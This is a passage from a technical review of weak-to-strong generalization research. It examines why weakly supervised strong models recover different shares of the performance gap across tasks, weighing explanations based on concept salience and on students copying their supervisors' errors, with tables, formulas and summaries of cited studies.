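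A few smaller differences may have favoured the language tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned the settings for those tasks on eight of the 22 datasets, using smaller models. They also initialised the language students' new output layer with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which suit a yes-or-no answer, but initialised the reward models' output with the weights for an arbitrary token. They did not test whether either choice affected PGR.

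The language figure is also a median over 22 datasets, while chess and reward modelling each have a single result. Reward modelling may therefore be no more unusual than the worst few language datasets.

Together, the training differences could explain much of the low recovery on chess, where nearly all of them would tend to lower it. They explain little of the low recovery on reward modelling, which used soft labels, two options and only one pass through the data. It would be fairly easy to test this directly on chess by training models to judge whether a given move is the best one, with soft labels, two passes and early stopping. If recovery then rose to the level of the language tasks, the training differences were the main cause of the low recovery on chess.

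### Recovery when the training is the same

EleutherAI used the same models and settings for all of its language datasets, yet PGR differed strongly between them. It concluded that nobody should assume weak-to-strong training has worked on a new task. To check whether it has, developers would need some labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets and trained every model for two epochs with a batch size of 40. The supervisor's written answers served as the weak labels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one exactly.

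The table lists the datasets by ceiling accuracy. All values are approximate readings from graphs. The PGR ranges cover several pairs of models and include results from both ordinary training and Zhou and colleagues' method for filtering the weak labels.

| Dataset | Task | Highest ceiling | Range of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | ≈ 55% | ≈ 20–100% |
| SCAN | Turning commands into a series of actions | ≈ 80% | ≈ 0% |
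| OpenBookQA | Questions about science facts | ≈ 80% | ≈ 0–80% |
| MC-TACO | Questions about time, such as how long events last | ≈ 85% | ≈ 0–30% |
| SciQ | School science questions | ≈ 90% | ≈ 60–140% |
| CREAK | Judging whether claims are true | ≈ 95% | ≈ 20–100% |
| ECQA | Commonsense questions | ≈ 95% | ≈ 30–100% |
| e-SNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | ≈ 98% | ≈ 0–100% |

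Ceiling accuracy predicts recovery poorly across these tasks. GSM8K has by far the lowest ceiling, yet recovery on it was about as high as on CREAK, where the ceiling is 40 points higher. SCAN and OpenBookQA have similar ceilings, but students recovered almost none of the gap on SCAN and up to about 80% of it on OpenBookQA.

The results don't rule out a weak link between ceiling accuracy and recovery. The three datasets on which even the best recovery was below 100% are all among the four with the lowest ceilings. If ceilings and recovery were unrelated, that would happen about one time in 14. But the pattern was noticed after the fact, the values are rough, and GSM8K is a large exception.

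Zhou and colleagues trained each student on all eight datasets together, so good labels for one task might have helped with another. They checked this by giving some tasks labels from a smaller supervisor, or by leaving those tasks out. Scores on the remaining tasks barely changed, so the differences in recovery probably come from the tasks rather than from training on them together.

Although the settings were identical, the tasks require different kinds of answers. A CREAK answer is either true or false, while a SCAN answer is a series of actions and counts as a failure if any action is wrong. This difference could explain some of the variation in the table.

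Averaged over the eight datasets, students trained in the ordinary way with the smallest supervisor had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 30%, and slightly less when the student had 7 billion parameters. In the 2023 study, PGR rose with student size on language tasks, and both studies included SciQ, OpenBookQA and MC-TACO. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of improving models that already perform well. If they are right, recovery is lower when the ceiling is higher, contrary to the usual summary of the 2023 results.

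On SCAN, the 1.8B supervisor was nearly always wrong, and its 4B student got only about 3% of the answers right. But the Qwen3 students did well on chess with a supervisor that was nearly as poor, so a poor supervisor does not always prevent a student from learning. The results may differ because of what the students had learned before finetuning. Chess games are common on the internet, while SCAN uses a small language that its creators invented for the test.

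## First explanation: the strong model already knows the easier tasks

What a student learned in pretraining may explain more than the contrast between chess and SCAN. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that weak-to-strong training may work when the concept behind a task is salient to the strong model, meaning that it is easy to draw out. The strong model then only has to identify the concept from the weak labels, not learn it from them. On this view, weak supervision works well on easy tasks because pretraining has already made their concepts salient.

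### What weak labels need to do

Labels can be quite bad and still point to the right concept. Suppose that the labels on two-way questions are right with probability *q* = 0.7 and that the mistakes are random. According to information theory, each label then carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the correct rule. A student choosing among a thousand equally plausible rules needs about 10 bits, or roughly 84 labels. If one of those rules is the correct one, the student can end up with every answer right, even though its supervisor got 30% wrong. With a million candidate rules it needs about 170 labels. A salient concept is one that the student finds plausible from the start, so it takes fewer labels to pick out.

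Most of the 2023 experiments had thousands of labels, far more than this calculation requires. But real supervisors' mistakes aren't random, and the student could also learn the rule "answer as the supervisor would", which fits the weak labels better than the correct rule does. So the student has to represent the correct concept, and that concept also has to be salient compared with its rivals.

If salience explains the differences between tasks, recovery should be higher on tasks where the strong model already does well from a prompt alone, or where a linear probe can predict the right answer from its internal representations. Recovery should also improve when something other than labels makes the concept more salient.

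A correlation between zero-shot accuracy and PGR would be weak evidence by itself, because PGR also includes ability that the strong model had before finetuning and that the weak labels did not damage.

### Prompts and probes in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven of their language datasets: SciQ, CosmosQA, QuAIL, Social IQa and three on moral judgment. The zero-shot prompt contained a description of the task and an instruction to answer 1 or 0. The five-shot prompt added five correctly labelled examples. Both prompts worked poorly at most model sizes and much better at the largest, where five-shot prompting became competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't convey much science, so the largest models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

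They then put weak labels in the prompts. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, so even a model that knows a task can be misled about what the trainer wants. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels still matched or beat naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

With correct labels, linear probes scored 72% and full finetuning scored 82%. The gap shows that, after pretraining alone, a simple classifier could not fully read most of the language concepts from the model's final layer. Burns and colleagues did not probe the other layers.

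Burns and colleagues next finetuned the model on weak labels, then trained a probe on correct ones. The probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, and was noticeably better than the naive student's own answers. The naive student therefore contained information about the correct answers that it didn't use. They concluded that finetuning on weak labels had made the correct concept more salient, despite the labels' mistakes. Because the probe needs correct labels, the procedure is useful only as a measurement. They reported no control that finetuned the model on the same texts without labels, so some of the six-point gain may come from training on that kind of text.

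These results fit the explanation, since large models had learned a good deal about language tasks and recovery there was fairly high. But the results are averages, so they don't show that recovery was higher on the datasets with better prompting or probe scores.

The evidence that raising salience helps is more direct. Generative finetuning, which uses no preference labels, raised PGR on reward modelling, even when Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor the same extra training.

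Yao and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with weak-to-strong performance across pretraining checkpoints of the same model. For Pythia on harmlessness comparisons, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy (*R*² ≈ 0.90) and predicted it better than the checkpoints' pretraining loss did. The correlation is less impressive because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen representations. A probe trained on correct labels is then almost the same as the ceiling model, so the students' accuracy would be expected to rise with the probe's. The correlation is also with accuracy rather than PGR, and it compares checkpoints of a model rather than tasks.

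The chess results fit this explanation poorly. The largest students were the best at chess beforehand but still recovered the smallest share of the gap, so their prior ability did not protect them from bad labels.

### Test questions in the training text

Many of the test tasks, or similar ones, probably appeared in the GPT-4 models' pretraining data. Burns and colleagues called this pretraining leakage and conjectured that it helps prompting more than finetuning, since prompts work best when they resemble pretraining text.

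Leakage could also make recovery differ between task families for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty. The language datasets are public, and their subjects are common online. The ratings in the ChatGPT comparisons were private and reflect particular raters following particular instructions. If leakage raised recovery only on the language tasks, reward modelling would show lower recovery even if it were no harder.

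They replied with the ImageNet experiment, in which students that had never seen a category label recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. These figures are close to those for the largest students on language tasks, so a model can recover that much without having seen the task performed. But the experiment does not measure how much leakage contributed to the results on the language datasets. It also uses object categories that look different from one another, so a model that learns to tell pictures apart may come close to learning the categories without labels. A skill such as judging a long proof may be harder to learn this way.

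A better test would use new language tasks that are easy but absent from the training text. Of the tasks tested so far, SCAN comes closest, and recovery on it was almost zero. But SCAN also requires the model to produce a whole series of actions without a mistake, so the lack of leakage is only one possible reason for the low recovery.

### A theory of feature elicitation

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the idea of drawing out latent knowledge into a mathematical model. A prompt and its reply become a list *x* of *d* random numbers. The true reward is a sum over *K* tasks:

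$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x).$$

In each task, the reward depends only on the position of *x* along one direction, *θ*. A curve called the link function converts that position into the reward. To learn a task, a model has to find that task's direction.

Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has given the strong model, for each task, a subspace that contains the right direction. The subspace has *s* dimensions, where *s* is much smaller than *d*. A smaller subspace leaves less to search, so *s* is a natural measure of salience. The weak supervisor is a small network that has almost learned the right direction for one target task. The strong model generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them from that task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them. Before the strong model trains on a score *z*, the algorithm clips *z* to a narrow range and replaces the clipped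 value with *z*e^*z*.

They prove that many of the student's neurons align with the target direction after about *s*^(3/2) examples. The student also keeps the directions for its other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons or a small enough weight in the reward. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels, with inputs from all *d* dimensions, can overwrite the directions of tasks that resemble the target.

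In this model, task difficulty is measured by the information exponent, *p*. The link function can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing degree, and *p* is the lowest degree above zero in the sum. If *p* is 1, the reward has an overall upward or downward trend that is easy to detect. If *p* is 4, the reward has no overall trend or simple curvature, so a model still far from the right direction gets almost no signal about which way to turn. In ordinary training, the strength of that signal is proportional to the model's current alignment with the right direction, raised to the power *p* − 1. At an alignment of 0.1, this power is 0.1 for *p* = 2 and 0.001 for *p* = 4.

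The table shows how the number of examples grows with *p*, using the sizes from Awano and Suzuki's simulation (*d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128). It leaves out constants, logarithms and the terms for final accuracy.

| Model | Examples needed | *p* = 4 | *p* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels, subspace unknown | *d*^(*p*−1) | 1.1 billion | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Weak supervisor, subspace known | *d*^(*p*/2) *s*^((*p*−2)/2) | 130 million | 1.8 × 10^13 |
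| Student trained on the supervisor's scores | *s*^(3/2) | 1,400 | 1,400 |

A harder task is far more demanding for the supervisor but no more demanding for the student. This is because Awano and Suzuki assume that the link function is even, meaning it gives the same reward at equal distances on either side of zero, and use a *z*e^*z* step that then reduces the effective exponent to 2 for every such task. Difficulty can still affect the student indirectly, because a supervisor with a limited number of correct labels will learn a hard task less accurately, and its errors limit how closely the theorem can guarantee that the student finds the direction.

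That limit is a serious problem for explaining PGR with this theory. The guaranteed error on the target task is never smaller than the supervisor's own, so the theorem is compatible with a PGR of zero. When Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that it learns the target direction while keeping abilities the supervisor never had. The proof also covers only the network's first layer, and the 2023 experiments did not use student-generated inputs or transform the labels this way. The theory explains how a student could learn a task quickly from a weak supervisor, but not why it would get more answers right than its supervisor on some tasks and not on others.

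Yao and colleagues' theory comes closer to addressing that question. It also gives each task a direction, but pretraining supplies a single starting direction instead of a subspace. Salience is defined without reference to recovery, as a number *ρ* between 0 and 1 that measures how well the dominant direction in the pretraining data matches the task. In their simulations, students beat the supervisor only when *ρ* was above a threshold. But the theory assumes an information exponent of at least 3 for every task, so it doesn't compare easy tasks with hard ones, and nobody has measured *ρ* for a real language task.

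### Using the student's answers where it knows them

Training a student on a weak supervisor's guesses seems wasteful for questions the student can already answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore trains the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The training data come from ARC, a set of science exam questions. The student answers each question from a prompt with four examples, and a question counts as known if the answer is correct. A new output added to the student is then trained to predict which questions are known.

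On the target dataset, the method uses the student's own answer as the label when P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, it combines the weak label with the labels of similar questions, giving the weak label 90% of the weight. The student in the table is Qwen-14B.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Naive PGR | Selective PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
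| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The method helped every time, but a good part of the improvement comes from using correct labels from ARC, which the naive student never gets. In a control with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the student learned to predict P(IK) on ARC but trained on all the weak labels as usual. Its PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. That is about three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a bit over a third on CosmosQA. So only the CosmosQA result strongly supports the idea that the improvement comes from choosing between the student's knowledge and the weak labels.

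BoolQ and CosmosQA have almost identical ceilings, yet in the naive results with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student recovered 4% of the gap on one and 21% on the other. Ceiling accuracy cannot account for that difference. Salience might, but the experiment did not measure how salient each task was before training.

P(IK) could have served as such a measure if it carried over to new tasks. The next table gives the classifier's ROC AUC, as a percentage, for separating questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, where guessing would score 50.

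| Dataset | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92 | 89 |
| CosmosQA | 88 | 80 |
| BoolQ | 85 | 79 |
| WinoGrande | 73 | 64 |
| GSM8K | 69 | 48 |

WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about pronouns, and GSM8K were much harder for the model than SciQ or CosmosQA. The paper concludes that P(IK) generalizes across tasks and difficulties, but the classifier trained on ARC did no better than guessing on GSM8K. The change of subject from science to arithmetic partly explains this, but even classifiers trained on the hard datasets were mediocre. The student's P(IK) was least reliable on the tasks where a supervisor would most need it. The main experiments included neither hard dataset.

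### Explanation or new name

Burns and colleagues listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among the open questions at the end of their 2023 paper. They suggested that a concept is salient if drawing it out requires little change to the model. Without a measure like this, the explanation is circular, because high recovery is the only sign that a concept was salient.

Later work often uses this reasoning. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw answers out of a model with no labels, or with labels only on an easier task. On political statements, most of the methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked which statements were true. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten points, while changing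 the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues proposed that political leaning and the character's opinion are more salient to the model. That is plausible, but their evidence for it is that the methods followed these features. They did not test weak-to-strong training, where the labels would at least match truth more closely than political leaning.

Zero-shot accuracy is independent of recovery but a poor measure of salience. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a dataset by itself. Their program starts from a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, with no contradictions such as two different answers to one sum both being labelled correct. They used three benchmarks, covering common misconceptions, maths solutions and the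 helpfulness of chat replies. Zero-shot accuracy on these was often no better than guessing, yet training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Judged by the training results, these concepts were about as salient as they could be, even though zero-shot accuracy made them look hardly salient.

The same study gives reason to doubt that easy tasks and salient tasks are the same. In one test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached only about 80% accuracy with correct labels, so the task is fairly hard by ceiling accuracy, but it did equally well with no outside labels. In another test, the model had to pick the better of two poems, where "better" was defined as mentioning the sun. Spotting a word is trivial, so the ceiling should be close to 100%, but the label-free method did no better than chance because the idea of a good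 poem doesn't suggest the sun. A few dozen weak labels might well have been enough to teach the model that rule.

The measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* depends only on how the two models represent a set of texts, so it is independent of recovery. But it doesn't use the labels, so for a given set of statements it would have the same value whether the task is to judge their truth or their political leaning, and it can't be used to tell which of the two concepts is salient.

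Salience helps explain why recovery differs between students on the same task. Extra pretraining and generative finetuning both improved results without improving the weak labels, and experimenters can set the amount of pretraining in advance. But salience is still mostly a new name for the differences in recovery between tasks. To test whether it explains them, researchers could take one pair of models and twenty or more datasets, and record how many correct labels the strong model needs to get close to its ceiling on each. The model should need few labels when the concept is salient. Researchers could then check whether the number of labels predicts PGR better than ceiling accuracy does.

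## Second explanation: errors on harder tasks are easier to copy

Salience is how easily the student finds the right concept. A student can also learn to copy its supervisor, and Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that recovery depends heavily on how easy the supervisor's mistakes are to imitate. If supervisors' mistakes are easier to imitate on harder tasks, this could explain why recovery differs between tasks.

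Random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a student treats 25 training questions as the same kind of question, and each label independently has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that most of the labels are right is then about 98%, so the student can learn the correct answer for that kind of question. If the supervisor always gets that kind wrong, all 25 labels point to the wrong answer and extra labels don't help.

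A small supervisor that can't judge the quality of replies might favour long ones, and a student could easily learn to do the same. On an easier task, the supervisor might get most questions right and fail only on oddly worded ones. Errors would then be more systematic on harder tasks, but they could also be less systematic, because a supervisor that can't do the task at all may answer almost at random.

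There is good evidence that the pattern of errors affects recovery on a given task, but very little that errors on harder tasks are easier to copy.

### Right answers kept, wrong answers corrected

If *w* is the supervisor's accuracy, *k* the share of its right answers that the student keeps and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the student corrects, then

$$\text{student accuracy} = wk + (1-w)c.$$

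The table applies this to two made-up tasks. The harder one has accuracies similar to those on reward modelling in 2023.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Right answers kept | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40% | 10% |
| Student accuracy | 78.5% | 61% |
| PGR | 0.43 | 0.10 |

On the easier task, the student loses 3.5 points by abandoning right answers and gains 12 by correcting wrong ones, a net gain of 8.5 points. On the harder task, it loses 3 and gains only 4, a net gain of 1 point.

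Copying doesn't explain the whole drop from 40% to 10%. The ceiling on the harder task is low, so even a well-trained strong model could correct fewer of the weak model's mistakes. Correcting 18% of them would be enough for a PGR of 0.43, so only the shortfall from 18% to 10% lowers recovery.

Wrong test labels can also make a student appear to copy its supervisor's errors. If 20% of the test labels on the easier task were wrong at random, the measured share of supervisor mistakes that the student corrects would fall from 40% to about 27%, because some of the apparent mistakes would be right answers that the student also gave. PGR would still be 0.43. Disagreement between raters could have this effect in reward modelling.

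On two-way questions, *c* can be worked out from student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer. With *s* for the student's accuracy and *A* for agreement,

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s-A}{1-w}\right).$$

A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than it answers correctly has therefore corrected fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement is 84.5% on the easier task above and 93% on the harder one.

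### Same accuracy, different mistakes

To test how much the pattern of errors matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, they took a mid-sized model's internal representation of each SciQ question, a long list of numbers, and trained linear probes on these lists. The supervisor's probe could use only some of the numbers, while the student's could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and gave hard labels to the other 13,000.

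These students did not improve much on their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. The experimenters then replaced the weak labels with correct labels, some of which they flipped at random to keep the accuracy the same. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

They also tried mixing the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the random errors were added, so the student removed those errors but kept the systematic ones. This may be why adding random noise to ordinary weak labels did not help in another of their experiments. The noise made the labels harder to copy, especially early in training, but it did not remove the supervisor's own mistakes.

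In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues took several of the language datasets and made new sets of labels for each, with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They flipped the correct labels of random items, the longest or shortest items, the items the ceiling model was least sure about, or the items it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets, although the questions, the student and the number of mistakes were the same.

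The same comparison on the ChatGPT data would be a good test of this explanation. If random flips raised recovery on reward modelling to the level they produce on language tasks, the supervisor's pattern of mistakes would probably explain the low recovery in 2023. If recovery stayed lower, the cause would probably be something else, such as low salience.

In the most extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"). Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, and the remaining recovery varied a lot between tasks. The questions themselves were no harder, so ease of copying alone can eliminate recovery.

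Real supervisors don't write their answers into the question, and the random flips are just as artificial in making errors hard to copy. Together these experiments show how much the structure of errors can change PGR, but not where real tasks fall within that range.

A student that can copy its supervisor does not always do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes a mathematical setting in which the student could perfectly imitate weak labels that look almost like random guesses. The student still learns the task if it has enough of these labels, because the true concept is more prominent in its representations than in the supervisor's.

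### Overfitting and agreement

If students pick up their supervisors' mistakes gradually, accuracy should rise early in training and then fall, as it did on reward modelling in 2023 for students much larger than their supervisors. The fall happened within a single pass through the data, so those students were not just memorising repeated examples. When students and supervisors were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising to the end of training.

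Students trained on a real supervisor's labels usually improved for a while and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest items. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

Research on image recognition fits this contrast. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that early stopping gave large image networks no visible benefit, even when many training labels were unpredictable. Their test performance was best after they had memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful because they also change the answers to new questions.

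*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a theoretical analysis of a simple case, a small two-layer image network trained by a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but training for too long could then make it worse.

Late training did less damage on reward modelling than on language tasks. Ideal early stopping added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling, against 15 on language tasks. One might expect the opposite if supervisors' errors were especially easy to copy on reward modelling. However, the reward models trained for only one pass and had less recovery to lose.

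Students may also copy mistakes from the start. In all three task families, naively finetuned students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have given some of the same wrong answers. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. When questions have two possible answers, this means the student corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

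Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity and the same training. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of much smaller models when finetuning data is limited. But less copying did not reliably bring higher PGR. As student size increased, agreement fell in all three task families, while PGR rose only on language tasks.

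*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured copying more directly. It sorted items by whether the supervisor got them right and whether the strong model trained on correct labels did, then checked how often the student was right. The table gives averages across all the study's datasets and model pairs.

| Supervisor | Strong model trained on correct labels | Student right on new items | Student right on its training items |
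|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% | 98% |
| Wrong | Right | 72% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 59% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 9% |

The second row shows the mistakes the student should have been able to avoid. The student repeated 44% of them on its training items but only 28% on new ones. It therefore copied some mistakes on the training items without learning a general rule that it applied to new questions. Part of the 28% may not be copying, since training the same model on a different half of the data changed about 11% of its answers.

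Combined with the average accuracies, the table implies that students kept about 95% of their supervisors' right answers and corrected about 41% of the wrong ones, almost exactly the rates in the easier example above. These estimates are rough, because they imply a student accuracy of about 84% when the actual average was 82.5%. The study did not publish the rates for each dataset, so they can't show whether students corrected fewer mistakes on harder tasks.

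In the third row, where only the supervisor had been right, students got 42% of the items right, far more than when both other models were wrong. They had apparently learned something from the supervisor that the strong model did not learn from correct labels, so copying is not always bad for the student.

### The misfit theorem

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shows when disagreement with the supervisor is bound to help. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number, and it measures the distance between two functions by their average squared difference:

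$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

Write *t* for the true function, *w* for the supervisor and *s* for the student. The theorem says that

$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w).$$

The last term, the misfit, is the student's error on the weak labels after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount, so if the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

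The theorem assumes that training finds the function closest to the supervisor among all those available to the student. The set of available functions must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it. Linear probes on a fixed representation form such a set. The set must also contain the true function.

The proof is short. Imagine moving a small distance from *s* towards *t*. Every point on the way is in the set, because the set is convex, so none can be closer to *w* than *s* is. This is only possible if

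$$\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(t-s)] \le 0.$$

Expanding the supervisor's error gives

$$d(w,t) = d(w,s) + d(s,t) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(t-s)],$$

and since the last term can only add to the total, *d*(*w*, *t*) is at least *d*(*w*, *s*) + *d*(*s*, *t*). In geometric terms, this is Pythagoras' theorem with an angle of at least 90 degrees.

For linear probes the angle is exactly 90 degrees. The ceiling error is zero, because the set contains the truth, so PGR in terms of squared error is simply

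$$\text{PGR} = \frac{d(s,w)}{d(w,t)}.$$

Here, PGR is the share of the supervisor's error that the student cannot reproduce. In the example it is 0.10/0.30, or a third. A student that can reproduce every mistake has a PGR of zero, much like the SciQ probes that could simulate their supervisors.

### When the student cannot represent the truth

A low ceiling may mean that no function available to the student matches the truth. The guarantee can then fail. Let *t̂* be the best function the student could learn from correct labels. For linear probes, the student's gain over its supervisor becomes

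$$d(s,w) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(t-\hat{t})].$$

The second term measures how much the supervisor gets right that the student cannot represent. Suppose that the true answer to every item contains a component of size 0.3, positive or negative, that the student cannot express, and the supervisor captures 0.2 of it. The student drops that component entirely, so the misfit is 0.04 and the gain is 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. The student is worse than its supervisor because part of what it failed to copy was correct.

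Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version with extra error terms for this case, but these terms can be so large that the bound allows the student to be worse than its supervisor. For example, if the ceiling error is 0.04 and the supervisor's error is 0.10, one of the terms in the proof is 2√(0.04 × 0.10), or about 0.13, which is more than the supervisor's error.

A low ceiling doesn't always cause this problem. If the ceiling is low because raters disagree at random, the supervisor can't predict the missing part either, so the second term is about zero and the gain again equals the misfit. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect low recovery on tasks with low ceilings, because the effect depends on why the ceiling is low.

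In experiments with artificial data, the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. It also followed the misfit closely when Charikar and colleagues used small models to supervise a larger one in predicting properties of molecules. But on one solubility dataset, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave −0.89, and a squared error can't be negative. The student's real error was 1.39, so the extra terms were large. When the experimenters had a strong model supervise a weak one, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy instead, which suggests that disagreeing with the supervisor helps only when the student is the more capable model.

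*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. It also covers some non-convex sets by averaging several strong models, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of models grows. The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy, which is why its students could improve in loss on BoolQ while their accuracy fell.

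The theorem is also hard to apply to full finetuning. If all of a large model's layers are trained, it may be able to represent the supervisor exactly, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. The small amount of data and training probably limited copying in the 2023 experiments, but the basic theorem doesn't account for either.

Other theoretical work suggests that students can remove more than random errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, studied a simple kind of regression in which error comes from variance, which is due to the particular training sample, and bias, which would remain on average across samples. They found that students could improve on their supervisors in settings where either source dominated. A student could even approach the best achievable rate of improvement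 when its supervisor's error did not shrink with more data.

### Are errors more alike on harder tasks?

Errors that the strong model already tends to make should be especially easy for it to pick up. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap with a score that corrects for accuracy. On two-way questions, ignoring the models' confidence, the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

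Two models with accuracies of 80% and 90% would agree 74% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 87% of the time, the score is 0.5.

The study found that students gained less on tasks where this score was high. This is some of the best support for the explanation, because the score comes from the student before weak-to-strong training. The score also depended mostly on the task, as the explanation requires. For the explanation to hold, the score must also be higher on tasks with lower ceilings, but the study did not report whether it was.

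Simply counting shared mistakes would not settle this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of items that two models both get wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, that share is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a strong model with 90% accuracy shares 24% of the mistakes made by a supervisor with 70% accuracy. On a harder task, where the strong model's accuracy is 70% and the supervisor's is 60%, it shares 47%. The share rises even though the correlation is the same and neither model has learned from the other.

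Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower error correlation between two models does not always mean many fewer shared mistakes. They used linear probes on the internal representations of 15 open models to classify claims as true or false. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. Choosing a supervisor from a different family may therefore do little to reduce shared mistakes, although this study did not train one model on another's answers.

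On some difficult material, models make very similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These mistakes did not cancel out in a majority vote of 15 models, which scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison doesn't include an easier subject, so it doesn't show whether mistakes are more similar on harder material.

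*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in three collections of 349, 71 and 20 models. This could make future supervisors' mistakes easier for students to copy. The 2023 finding that larger students copied less is consistent with this, because in those experiments the supervisor stayed small while the student grew.

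The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from the same 130 models. The experimenters grouped questions from two broad benchmarks by how many models answered them correctly and calculated the similarity score for each group. The score was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and rose slightly on the hardest questions. If errors on harder questions were much more systematic, the rise should have been larger.

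This is only indirect evidence against the explanation. The groups contained hard and easy questions from the same benchmarks, not hard and easy tasks. The models in each pair also had similar accuracy, unlike a weak supervisor and a strong student. Mistakes in reward modelling could still be unusually easy to copy, but if so, the reason may be something particular to judging replies rather than the task's difficulty.

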